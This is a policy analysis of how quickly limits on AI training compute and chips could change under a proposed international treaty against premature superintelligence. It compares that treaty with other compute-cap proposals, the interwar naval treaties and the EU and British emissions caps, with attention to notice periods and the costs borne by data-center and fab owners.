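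The bureau can act this quickly because the Export Control Reform Act lets it change such rules without prior notice or public comment. A longer review interval would not have restrained it, because none of these changes came from a scheduled review. Congress could restrain it by passing a law that sets a minimum notice period and lists the events that would justify a faster change. A later government could repeal that law, but only with a vote in Congress, whereas the bureau ended enforcement of the 2025 quotas with an announcement.

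## A draft treaty whose limits can change at once

The US government changed its chip rules faster than companies could plan for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that is designed to allow fast changes. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to postpone ASI, possibly for decades, because they think that building it too soon could lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, though the authors acknowledge that neither government is willing to sign it today.

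### Limits on training, clusters and production

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored sites |
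| Making AI chips | No figure yet | Members' governing council may cap yearly output |

The training thresholds are use limits, and a production cap would be a hardware limit. The cluster rule caps only what owners may keep outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even if they ran efficiently, they would need a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so secretly training a banned model on them would be impractical.

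The draft treaty sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP to leave a margin of safety. In August 2025, that was a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art. But if algorithms have improved at 3× a year since then, a developer can now do with 10^24 FLOP what took about 4 × 10^24 at the time. That is more than DeepSeek-V3 used, so the margin would already be gone, although no government has signed the treaty.

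### How a limit changes

A technical body under a Director-General would run the agreement day to day, and an Executive Council would oversee it. The council would start with the United States and China as its members and could add others.

Suppose researchers discover a training method that needs only a tenth of the compute. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could lower the ban from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP that day, without asking either government. The new limit would apply for thirty days, and would stay if both governments approved it in that time. If either refused, or the council failed to decide, the ban would return to 10^24.

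The Director-General could use the same power to change how large an unmonitored cluster can be and which research is restricted, but only the council could cap chip production, and it would need consensus to do so.

Each council member could also veto the technical body's decisions in general, and that clause has no waiting period. So a government could probably cancel an emergency change well before the thirty days were up.

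The draft sets no timetable for less urgent changes. The technical body would propose them, and either council member could block them. Amending the articles themselves would require consensus on the council, and other countries could only make suggestions. The council would also hold a review conference, open to all members, every three years. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter interval than the five years used for the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons, and they think even three years may be too long.

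*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made an emergency change more likely to last. Its council had 15 members, none with a veto. If they could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting could confirm the change. With the minimum of ten members present and voting, six votes would be enough.

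The paper presents the need for consensus as a protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. The resulting veto also gives investors some protection against a lasting cut. But a deadlock would leave the old limit in place while algorithms improved.

### Why the authors want speed

Steady algorithmic progress would not require overnight changes. At 3× a year, it effectively loosens a limit by about 10% a month, so a review every few months could keep up. The paper is more concerned with sudden jumps. It cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could come with little warning, and a conference held every three years might respond far too late.

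The technical body would look for such jumps by testing models that developers train within the limits. It would also watch for new ways of using existing models, since a better prompting method can make a model more capable without further training.

The draft would also restrict the research that makes fast revision necessary. Members would control or prohibit work on more efficient training methods, chip manufacturing and AI chip design. If this succeeded, the capabilities developers could reach within a fixed limit would barely grow, so the limit would rarely need to change. Data center owners would know which chips they could install on opening day, because there would be no new generations. Chipmakers would lose the products for which they are building new fabs.

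But research would be hard to police. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to monitor, but a small group with ordinary computers might still work on a different approach to AI. The Director-General's emergency power is partly a safeguard against research that the ban fails to stop.

### What data center owners could keep

Companies could keep running existing models. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could normally stay where they are, under private ownership, once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips to larger sites but could still use them remotely. The technical body would have to approve each chip sale within or between member countries, with 14 days' notice and a presumption of approval.

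Large-scale training would almost disappear. By the paper's figures, 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in less than three hours. The Abilene campus, with about a million, would reach it in about 16 minutes. The technical body could allow larger runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but most of the campus would have to make money by running existing models. Prices for that work would probably fall sharply as every company turned to it.

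Most of an owner's loss would therefore come when the agreement took effect. Later cuts to the training limit would add little to that loss, because a $500,000 cluster running for two years could complete the largest legal training run.

The technical body could also order an owner to switch off a site's chips if it decided that it could no longer verify how they were being used, which could cost the owner much more. The order would need no advance notice and have no thirty-day limit, though either council member could veto it. CoreWeave's rent at Helios, for example, averages $1 billion a year, so each month of shutdown there would waste about $82 million in rent alone.

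The freedom to run existing models may also not last. It was based on the models of August 2025, which did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of ASI much. The paper adds that once a model could automate a large part of AI development, governments would need to control how companies run models as well as how they train them. Anthropic recently warned investors about AI speeding up its progress, so a treaty negotiated now might restrict running models too, which would remove the main remaining use for these data centers.

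### Stricter rules for chip factories

The draft treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Even a sale between two companies in the same member country would need the whole council's agreement, with no presumption of approval. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many more. They particularly want to stop a country from joining the agreement, building up a chip industry and then leaving.

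If the agreement were in force by September 2027, China could block delivery of the first tools for TSMC's third Arizona fab, which would add a political condition to a project that already takes years. The draft does not restrict tools for other advanced chips within and between member countries, but the same tools can make phone processors and AI processors. The draft leaves the exact definitions to an annex that has not been written.

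The council could also cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year, with the aim of allowing "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". The draft gives no figure for the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each lasts five years, replacing them takes roughly 4 million chips a year. The example fab in the section on TSMC could make 7.2 million large chips a year with the 60% of its capacity planned for AI, enough for 3.6 million processors if each needs two. One fab could therefore nearly replace the world's stock as it wears out. The stock has grown since that count, but a cap near the replacement rate would still leave much of the planned AI capacity without AI orders.

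A country's withdrawal from the treaty would be worse for owners than any cap. The country would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, remove its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. A fab owner could lose its tools because its own government decided to withdraw.

### Notice, compensation and half-built sites

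The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets no minimum notice period for a new limit. It gives members 120 days after it takes effect to find all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and bring them into monitored sites. An appendix on staged implementation divides this work by cluster size.

| Time after entry into force | Clusters under monitoring |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents |
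| Day 10 | Above 1,000 |
| Day 100 | Above 100 |
| Year 2 | All above 16 |

This schedule does little to protect investment. The largest owners come first because their chips are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. The appendix has no stages for lowering the training limits, and it allows two years for the smallest covered clusters, although the main text sets a 120-day deadline.

Another appendix describes how governments might build up to the agreement, starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information. Negotiations over the training ban and chip production would come in the third of six stages. The earlier stages would give investors some warning, but the sequence is hypothetical and has no dates.

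The paper discusses compensation only in connection with moving chips. Governments could buy chips outright, subsidize electricity for owners who cooperate, or buy broken chips at a reduced price in order to supervise their destruction. The paper also notes that the US government must pay compensation if it seizes private property for public use. It proposes no compensation for an owner who keeps the chips but loses the right to train on them, or for a company with a take-or-pay contract.

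They do not cover half-built sites either. A data center under construction could probably still receive chips, because sales between members would have a presumption of approval. Some unfinished buildings might be useful for housing chips from smaller sites. But if the council capped chip production, someone would have to decide which buildings got chips, and the draft has no rule for dividing them between countries or companies. An unfinished fab would be in a weaker position because its owner would need the council's consent for the remaining tools.

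### Revision clauses in other proposals

Other drafters would change the limits more slowly or leave the timing open. According to Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) sets a threshold of 10^21 FLOP and provides for a meeting in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) also proposes yearly talks on the threshold. An owner could plan around a known meeting date, though the new threshold would still be uncertain.

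Scholefield and colleagues would let government AI safety institutes set and revise the threshold. Crossing it would trigger audits instead of an automatic ban, and development would have to pause only if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. Their treaty has no fixed review interval, but they cite Heim and Koessler's recommendation that regulators revise training thresholds as often as "every couple of months".

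*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes regularly convening an expert panel and letting regulators act quickly on its advice. It cites the EU AI Act, under which the European Commission can update compute thresholds without full parliamentary approval. It also suggests that regulators could lower the threshold when a model reaches a given score on broad capability tests with less compute than earlier models needed. This would work as a reopener tied to published evidence, so investors could follow the same results as the regulator.

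The same authors propose chip production quotas modeled partly on those of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production limits for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate use. They would also license each chip for a finite number of operations, after which its owner would need a new license. A regulator could then tighten a limit on chips already in use by refusing to renew their licenses.

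| Proposal | Training threshold (FLOP) | Who revises it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10^21 | Member states | At least yearly |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Director-General, then council | At once, with approval needed to last beyond 30 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Regulators advised by experts | Regularly, with quick changes possible |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Left open | AI safety institutes | No set interval |

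Koopmanschap and Barten also list two proposals from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and others and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Both would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, a threshold a thousand times higher than the ban at 10^24. But they would also cap computing speed. *A Narrow Path* sets the cap at 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* sets it at 10^20, or about 100,000. If these caps applied to a whole campus, Abilene's owners would have to idle about 99% of its computing power under *A Narrow Path* and 90% under *Keep the Future Human*. Scher and colleagues set no maximum size for a monitored site, so their training ban, though stricter, would leave far more hardware running.

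A limit can also be changed faster than it can be enforced. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling system outside. The Director-General could cut the limit for unmonitored clusters from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents in a day, but inspectors might need years to find the additional clusters this covered. A lower training limit would be much easier to enforce immediately at large sites that already had inspectors.

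### Would governments sign?

A government might refuse to join an agreement whose limits could change overnight. It would be accepting obligations it had not seen, and its companies would have to explain that risk to lenders.

Scher and colleagues have a fairly good answer for the United States and China, since neither would have to follow an emergency change for more than thirty days without consenting to it. Scher and colleagues want careful review partly because overzealous officials might otherwise impose misguided restrictions. They also note that the Chemical Weapons Convention has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments, and that naval powers accepted limits in 1922 that required them to scrap existing warships. As for the cost, they reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments once leaders understand the danger.

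The veto creates a different problem, because a government would have a reason to block a cut that hurt its own companies more than the other side's. The draft therefore guarantees a fast first response but not a lasting one. That may be enough to stop a dangerous training run while the two governments negotiate, but the run could go ahead if the talks failed.

Other countries would have less protection because they could not veto a change, although the council could invite some of them to its discussions. The draft limits the number of decision-makers on purpose, to keep the agreement flexible. US and Chinese influence, access to AI chips and, if necessary, sanctions are expected to bring other countries in. A country such as Malaysia might still prefer the draft to the present system, because Washington alone changed the rules for Malaysia's chip imports in November, whereas a lasting change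 under the draft would also need Beijing's agreement.

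## Warship quotas under the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies, mainly by capping the total tonnage of their battleships. The draft AI treaty cites this agreement as evidence that great powers will give up weapons they already own. The negotiators also accounted for lead times, setting quotas that allowed for the three years or so it took to build a battleship.

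### The quotas of 1922

The five powers signed the treaty in February 1922, and it took effect in August 1923. The figures below are in tons and come from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). "Battleship" here means the treaty's wider term "capital ship", which covered any warship other than an aircraft carrier that was above 10,000 tons or had guns above 8 inches.

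| Power | Battleships kept | Battleship quota | Aircraft carrier quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,850 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 558,950 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 217,700 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 179,900 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Four of the five powers kept more than their quota, because the quota applied to the ships they would build as replacements. Each would shrink its fleet to the limit as it retired old ships. The United States and Britain would each end up with 15 battleships of 35,000 tons, the largest size allowed, but not until the early 1940s.

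The limits also applied to each country's rivals, which made them easier to accept. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister saw that if Japan accepted a cap, the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japanese interests in the Pacific.

### How construction time entered the schedule

The treaty let a power replace a battleship 20 years after its completion and start building the successor after 17, so that the new ship could be ready when the old one reached its age limit. With a few exceptions, the treaty also barred the powers from starting any battleship until November 12, 1931, ten years after the conference opened.

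The replacement tables in the British government's edition of the treaty, FCDO (1924), apply the three-year gap between start and completion to each ship. The United States could start two battleships in 1931 and finish them in 1934, when it would scrap the *Florida*, the *Utah* and the *Wyoming*. The American and British tables list every start up to 1939 and every completion up to 1942, so a navy could see its whole building program 20 years ahead, although the treaty could end as early as December 31, 1936.

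The negotiators also anticipated late deliveries. A navy normally had to begin disabling an old ship when its replacement was complete, but it had to begin within four years of starting the replacement even if the new ship was unfinished. That allowed one year of slack and stopped a navy from keeping an old ship indefinitely by never finishing its replacement. A compute regulator could apply the same rule to chips, letting an owner prepare replacements early but setting a last date for switching off the old ones.

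### Half-built ships

The treaty required the powers to dispose of every battleship they were not allowed to keep, including ships still in the yards. The American scrapping list has 13 unfinished ships, and the Japanese list has six, plus eight that Japan had planned but not started. Navies had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make these ships unfit for war and 18 months to finish scrapping them. The US Navy had launched one of the 13, the *Washington*, in September 1921, and sank it as a target in November 1924.

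The treaty let countries complete some unfinished projects if they scrapped older ships. The United States could complete two battleships of the *West Virginia* class if it then scrapped the *Delaware* and the *North Dakota*. Britain could build two new ships totalling at most 70,000 tons if it scrapped four old ones totalling 91,500 tons. A compute regulator could offer the owner of a half-built data center a similar trade, in which the site opens only as the owner retires older chips.

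Each power could also turn two battleships due to be scrapped into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, "in order to effect economy". The United States did this with the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, and Japan with the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. The conversions counted towards the carrier quota, and two of the maximum size would use up about half of the American allowance and about four fifths of Japan's.

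The negotiators could decide on each ship by name because there were only a few dozen. Texas alone has hundreds of data centers planned, so a compute quota would need a general rule for unfinished projects.

### Two ways to reopen the treaty

Article XXI gave the powers two routes to revision. Any of them could call a conference if it believed a change of circumstances had materially affected its security at sea. The United States also had to arrange a conference as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years, because of "possible technical and scientific developments". If the powers met and failed to agree, the 1922 quotas would stay in force.

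The technical review conference was due in August 1931, eight years after the treaty entered into force and less than three months before the halt on new battleships ended. Governments that meant to start building that autumn would probably have settled their designs and budgets before the conference could meet.

An arms race in cruisers forced an earlier revision. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, explains that Britain wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. The delegates gave up on limiting the number of cruisers and instead limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Britain also tried to ban submarines, but France led the opposition and the treaty left them unrestricted.

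Navies then built cruisers up to the size limit. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) attributes the design of these ships almost entirely to the treaty, since naval architects wanted the most powerful ship that would not count as a battleship. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on limits, and by 1929, in Hall's account, Britain and the United States were close to a cruiser race. A cap on AI chips that left out other processors would encourage the same kind of substitution.

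### The London treaty of 1930

The five powers met again in London, more than a year before the technical review was due. The treaty they signed in April 1930 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) extended the battleship halt to the end of 1936, though France and Italy could still build some ships they were already entitled to. The United States and Britain each gave up ten battleships that the 1922 tables had allowed them to start between 1931 and 1936. The two countries and Japan agreed to retire nine old battleships early, keeping a few for training.

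The three largest navies therefore never used the 17-year rule for battleships while the Washington treaty lasted. The 1922 schedule allowed them to start building new ships from 1931, but they cancelled those plans about 18 months before they could have started the first one. They could do so easily because they had not yet begun construction and wanted to save money.

Those three powers also accepted tonnage quotas for smaller warships, which applied at the end of 1936. France and Italy did not join this part of the treaty.

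| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The treaty set lead times by type of ship. A navy could start replacing a cruiser or submarine three years before the year it reached its age limit, but a surface ship of 3,000 tons or less only two years before. Before the treaty expired, navies could also start replacing cruisers and submarines that would reach their age limit as late as 1939, and destroyers that would reach theirs as late as 1938. The US chip allocations of 2025 had no equivalent.

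Article 21 was a reopener clause that let any of the three powers exceed its own limits if a country outside these quotas built ships that threatened that power's security. It had to tell the other two how much it would build and why, but it did not need their consent. The other two could then make proportionate increases.

Nobody invoked the clause over France and Italy, although their growing fleets of smaller ships worried Britain. Hall explains that Britain feared destroying the balance with the United States and Japan. Any British increase aimed at the Mediterranean would have entitled Japan to build more in the Pacific. A compute treaty with a similar clause could have the same problem, since a government that raised its quota in response to an outsider would also raise its main rival's.

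### How well the limits held

The battleship quotas largely worked. Hall finds that they closely determined fleet sizes and that the 1922 treaty brought a real reduction. They lasted partly because warships were changing slowly. Hall calls the pace of technical change between the wars extremely slow compared with the 20 years before 1914 or after 1945. The treaty itself may have caused some of that slowness, since it stopped navies from building new battleships and restricted changes to old ones.

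The quotas were less successful as a limit on naval power. The most important advances of the period were in aviation, radar and anti-submarine methods, and a cap on battleship tonnage could not restrain them. The negotiators had at least foreseen that carriers would change quickly. They classed every carrier existing or under construction in November 1921 as experimental, so navies could learn from these early designs and replace them at any age within the carrier quota.

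For smaller ships, the prospect of another conference affected building as much as the limits did. Britain and the United States stayed well below their 1930 quotas for several years. Hall's reasons include tight budgets, the belief that war was not imminent, and both governments' expectation that the next conference would lower the limits. Building up to a quota made little sense if they would soon have to scrap the new ships. The British Treasury encouraged this expectation because it wanted to spend less. Frequent reviews of a compute quota could similarly discourage investment if owners expected each review to lower the quota.

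Japan built up to its treaty limits and sometimes exceeded them. It declared two classes of cruiser at 10,000 tons, but the ships reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more. Its 1931 and 1934 building programs also included many ships due for completion in 1937, just after the treaties would expire.

### Why Japan left

On December 29, 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. The deadline for ending it at the earliest possible date was two days later. Any one of the five powers could terminate the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice.

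Japan's main complaint was the ratio, which set its battleship quota at three fifths of the American and British ones. The note that accompanied the notice, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, called for an end to the ratio system and for abolishing "aggressive war vessels" or limiting them as far as possible. A press report from that month, Papers Past's *Full Security*, adds that Japan wanted a common upper limit for all the powers. US Secretary of State Hull (1934) replied in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, which did not require equal fleets.

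Naval and nationalist circles in Japan resented the ratio from the start and throughout the 1920s. According to Hall, the London treaty then set off a constitutional crisis that weakened civilian control of the navy. Hall calls the ratio a disastrous mistake, partly because it isolated the pro-Western leaders who had accepted it. In Washington, the British delegate Arthur Balfour had called it "a practical principle of easy application" and admitted that it was not based on a calculation of what each navy needed.

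Two years' notice gave the other powers time to negotiate but not to build. The United States and Britain could not start a new battleship until January 1937, and each ship took three years to build, so the first would be ready in 1940. A state that left a compute agreement would have a similar head start over the other members if it had already prepared sites and fabs.

### The London treaty of 1936

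The United States, France and Britain signed a weaker agreement in March 1936, with no limits on total tonnage. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps) capped the size and guns of individual ships. It also required each government to share its yearly building program and to send details of each ship at least four months before starting construction.

One limit changed automatically. Battleship guns could not exceed 14 inches, but the maximum would rise to 16 if any Washington signatory had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose. Navies had known both possible values for a year, but a navy that wanted to start a ship in early 1937 had to choose its guns before it knew which limit would apply.

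If a non-signatory built a ship that broke the size and gun limits, the signatories could also depart from them after three months of consultation. Another clause let them change their yearly programs for almost any "change of circumstances". Hall thought the loopholes "big enough to steam a battleship through" and found that the agreements of the later 1930s had no effect on what their signatories built. The cap on battleship size rose from 35,000 to 45,000 tons after only a few years. Navy General Board, a naval history site, says the powers agreed to the increase separately.

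### Rigidity or politics?

Historians and arms control writers disagree about why the system failed. One view is that it tied its members to limits that no longer suited them. Hall writes that after 1931 the Western powers found that the limits restrained them more than Japan, and that the system's collapse showed the weakness of arms limits that were "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive". Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes a harsher view, popular with later critics of nuclear arms control, that the treaties left the United States unprepared for the Second World War.

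The other view is that no clauses could have survived the politics of the 1930s. Hall provides evidence for this too, observing that few powers wanted limits in 1935 and 1936. *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025), a Libertarian Institute review of the naval historian John Jordan's work, interprets Jordan as showing that the 1922 treaty achieved its limited aims and served all five powers fairly well. The reviewer thinks it unfair to judge a treaty about warships by whether it prevented a world war. The institute campaigns against military intervention, so it has a reason to favor this reading.

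Politics explains the end of the treaty system better than rigidity does. The powers had revised the system after eight years and could have met sooner, and Britain and the United States were not using their full quotas for smaller ships. Japan objected to ranking below them, and more frequent reviews would not have changed that unless Britain and the United States had conceded equality. Rigidity explains more of what went wrong earlier, when cruisers had no total limit for eight years and navies competed to build them.

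### Where the comparison with compute is weak

Battleships lost their value slowly. Under the 1922 treaty they were expected to serve for 20 years, and the 1936 treaty raised the figure to 26. Construction took three years, only 15% of the original 20-year lifespan. The Abilene campus took 29 months to build, nearly half of the five years over which an owner might write off its chips. Battleship limits could tolerably wait eight years for a technical review, but a fixed compute quota could loosen several thousandfold in that time.

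Navies also could not improve a battleship much without a visible refit. The 1922 treaty let them add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each existing ship but, with a few exceptions, barred heavier guns and side armor. AI developers can make the same chips more useful by changing software, and an inspector outside the building cannot see that change.

The largest difference from compute quotas is that the governments that signed the treaty owned the ships, so they could weigh the loss of a half-built battleship against the money they would save by not finishing or running it. They had no tenants or take-or-pay contracts. A government that cut a compute quota would impose most of the loss on private companies and their lenders.

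Private shipbuilders are a closer match, particularly for chip fabs. Hall describes how British yards suffered from the shortage of naval orders in the 1920s, with some turning to merchant ships and others closing. Makers of guns and armor plate were hit hardest because they had few other customers, and the Admiralty ended up working with a single supplier, Vickers-Armstrong, to keep its plant and skilled workers in place. American yards suffered less. Many had built merchant ships before the war and were glad to return to them. A fab with enough other customers could similarly go back to making phone chips.

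## Emissions caps in the EU and Britain

Unlike naval quotas, emissions caps apply mostly to private companies, whose power plants and factories last for decades. The European Union has capped many of these companies' emissions since 2005, and Britain has set national limits under a 2008 law. Both announce their limits years ahead, and both have had to decide what to do when a limit becomes outdated.

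### How the cap reaches a power plant

In the EU Emissions Trading System, a company must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. The cap sets how many allowances governments issue each year. They auction some and give others away, and companies can trade them. Between 2013 and 2025, companies received 9.2 billion free allowances and governments auctioned 8.8 billion, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026).

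No plant has a cap of its own. When the overall cap tightens, allowances tend to cost more, and an owner can pay more, run the plant for fewer hours or invest in cleaner equipment. The cap can therefore make a plant unprofitable long before it wears out, even though it doesn't require any plant to close. In its modelling, the International Energy Agency (IEA) assumed that a gas plant lasts 25 years and a coal plant 40. On that assumption, a coal plant that opened in 2005, when the trading system began, would run until 2045, so its owner could not have known most of the caps that would apply during its lifetime.

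### Trading periods and yearly cuts

The EU has lengthened its trading periods over time. Since 2013 it has also announced a yearly cut in the cap. The cut is a percentage of a fixed baseline, so the cap falls by the same number of allowances each year until the rate changes.

| Period | Yearly cut | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2007 | None | Trading begins |
| 2008 to 2012 | None | Companies can save unused allowances for the next period |
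| 2013 to 2020 | 1.74% | A reserve starts to absorb surplus allowances in 2019 |
| 2021 to 2030 | 2.2%, then 4.3% from 2024 and 4.4% from 2028 | A 2023 law raises the rate partway through |
| 2031 to 2040 (proposed) | 3.7%, then 1.7% from 2036 | The EU is still negotiating |

The price of an allowance was near zero when the first period ended in 2007, because governments had issued more allowances than companies needed and companies could not save the spare ones for 2008. The price had already fallen sharply in spring 2006, when the first emissions reports showed the surplus.

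Letting companies save allowances solved that problem but carried later surpluses forward. Companies entered 2013 with 1.75 billion unused allowances, nearly a year's worth of emissions at the time. The surplus built up because the recession had cut industrial output and because companies had used about 1.1 billion international credits, earned by cutting emissions outside the EU, in place of allowances.

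The yearly cut in the EU's emissions cap nearly doubled in 2024, partway through the ten-year period that began in 2021, so owners could not count on one rate for the whole period. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026), the Commission proposed the last major revision in 2021 and lawmakers adopted it in 2023. Owners therefore had more than two years' warning that the rate might rise, but at most a year between the final law and the new rate.

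### The Market Stability Reserve

In 2015 the EU decided to create the Market Stability Reserve, which adjusts the supply of allowances by formula. Allowances cost well below €10 at the time, according to *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn* (Budín, 2026), and the EU wanted a price high enough to encourage investment in cutting emissions. The reserve began operating in 2019, so companies had more than three years' notice.

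Each year the Commission counts the surplus, meaning the allowances that companies could still use. The reserve then follows four rules.

| Surplus | Action over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Withdraw 24% of the surplus |
| 833 million to 1,096 million | Withdraw everything above 833 million |
| 400 million to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | Release 100 million |

The calculation for 2025 starts with 20,593 million allowances and credits supplied, including those saved from before 2013. Subtracting 19,569 million for emissions and a few voluntary cancellations leaves a surplus of 1,023.5 million. This falls in the second band, so the reserve withdraws 1,023.5 − 833 = 190.5 million. A year earlier the surplus was 1,148 million, and the reserve withdrew 24% of it, or 275.5 million.

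The second band prevents a sudden jump in withdrawals. At a surplus of 1,096 million, both formulas give a withdrawal of 263 million. If the 24% rule applied all the way down to 833 million, a difference of one allowance could change the withdrawal from zero to 200 million, which would give companies a strong reason to influence the count. A compute regulator who used a formula would need to avoid similar jumps.

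The reserve takes allowances out of future auctions, so companies keep the ones they already own. But it acts slowly. The Commission published the surplus for the end of 2025 around the start of June 2026, and the withdrawals run from September 2026 to August 2027, which is 8 to 20 months after the end of 2025.

Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled any allowances in the reserve above 400 million, so the reserve now permanently lowers the cap instead of only delaying supply. The EU cancelled 270.5 million allowances on January 1, 2025, and more than 3 billion in total, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026).

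### Did the reserve steady expectations?

Allowance prices have risen a great deal since 2015. S&P Global reported a price of €79.11 on July 17, 2026. The reserve and the faster yearly cuts probably both contributed, but the price alone doesn't show how much each did.

The surplus shrank slowly. Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reported in May that the surplus had fallen below the reserve's upper threshold for the first time, seven years after the reserve began and 13 years after companies carried the original surplus into 2013. The reserve has only ever taken allowances in, as the bank ING points out, so nobody knows how well it would work in a shortage.

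The formula makes each year's correction fairly predictable, so ING could forecast further withdrawals before the Commission published its count. Forecasting a decade ahead is harder, because cancellation makes the total supply depend on what companies do. If companies expect high prices and save allowances, the surplus grows and the EU cancels more, which pushes prices up further. Expecting low prices has the opposite effect. An investor therefore has to guess how many allowances other companies will save as well as how much they will emit.

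The formula can also change for political reasons. In April 2026, after politicians called for the EU to weaken or even suspend the trading system, the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances. Energy Connects' *EU Offers Carbon Market Concessions to Tame Energy Prices* reported that some traders had priced in a more drastic step. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch warned that ending cancellation would bring back oversupply and low prices, according to Carbon Pulse's *Axing MSR ‘invalidation clause’ risks new oversupply shock in EU carbon market* (2026).

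Lawmakers reached a compromise in October that kept cancellation but raised the threshold from 400 million to 700 million allowances. Parliament approved the deal in November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. The adopted text justifies the larger reserve as protection against a shortage in the late 2030s and early 2040s. The extra 300 million allowances are more than one and a half times this year's withdrawal.

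BloombergNEF's *EU Carbon Market* (2025) had already treated the reserve's rules as uncertain, comparing its main forecast with scenarios in which those rules were different. On this evidence, the reserve made yearly adjustments easier to predict but gave investors another set of rules that politicians could change.

### The 2026 review

EU law requires regular reviews of the emissions trading system, and the current review will set the rules for 2031 to 2040. In July, the Commission proposed slowing the yearly cuts to the cap, keeping some free allowances for longer and lowering the reserve's withdrawal rate from 24% to 12%. The lower withdrawal rate may have surprised investors least, since BloombergNEF's main forecast already assumed a 12% rate from 2031.

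The slower cuts matter more. If the old and new percentages use the same baseline, the cap would fall by 27% of that baseline over ten years under the new rate. The current rate would remove up to 44%, enough to bring the cap to about zero. Slower cuts would help the owner of an old steelworks. But loosening a limit can also strand investments, and a company that had built a low-carbon plant because it expected scarce, expensive allowances could lose money.

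The proposal could still change. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported in November on a leaked compromise with further concessions on free allowances and international credits. The Council and Parliament hope to reach political agreement by the end of March 2027, according to Linklaters' *EU ETS Commission publishes proposal for the revised emissions trading system* (2026). Agreement by then would give owners almost four years' notice of the new path.

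If the talks fail, the cap will keep falling at 4.4% a year, because the present rate has no end date. Under the draft AI treaty, deadlock would leave the training limit unchanged while better algorithms made it possible to train more capable models within it. The treaty's drafters could copy the EU by scheduling cuts that continue unless governments agree to stop them.

### British carbon budgets

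Britain gives much longer notice. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to set a carbon budget for each five-year period about eleven and a half years before the period starts. The government must first take advice from the independent Climate Change Committee.

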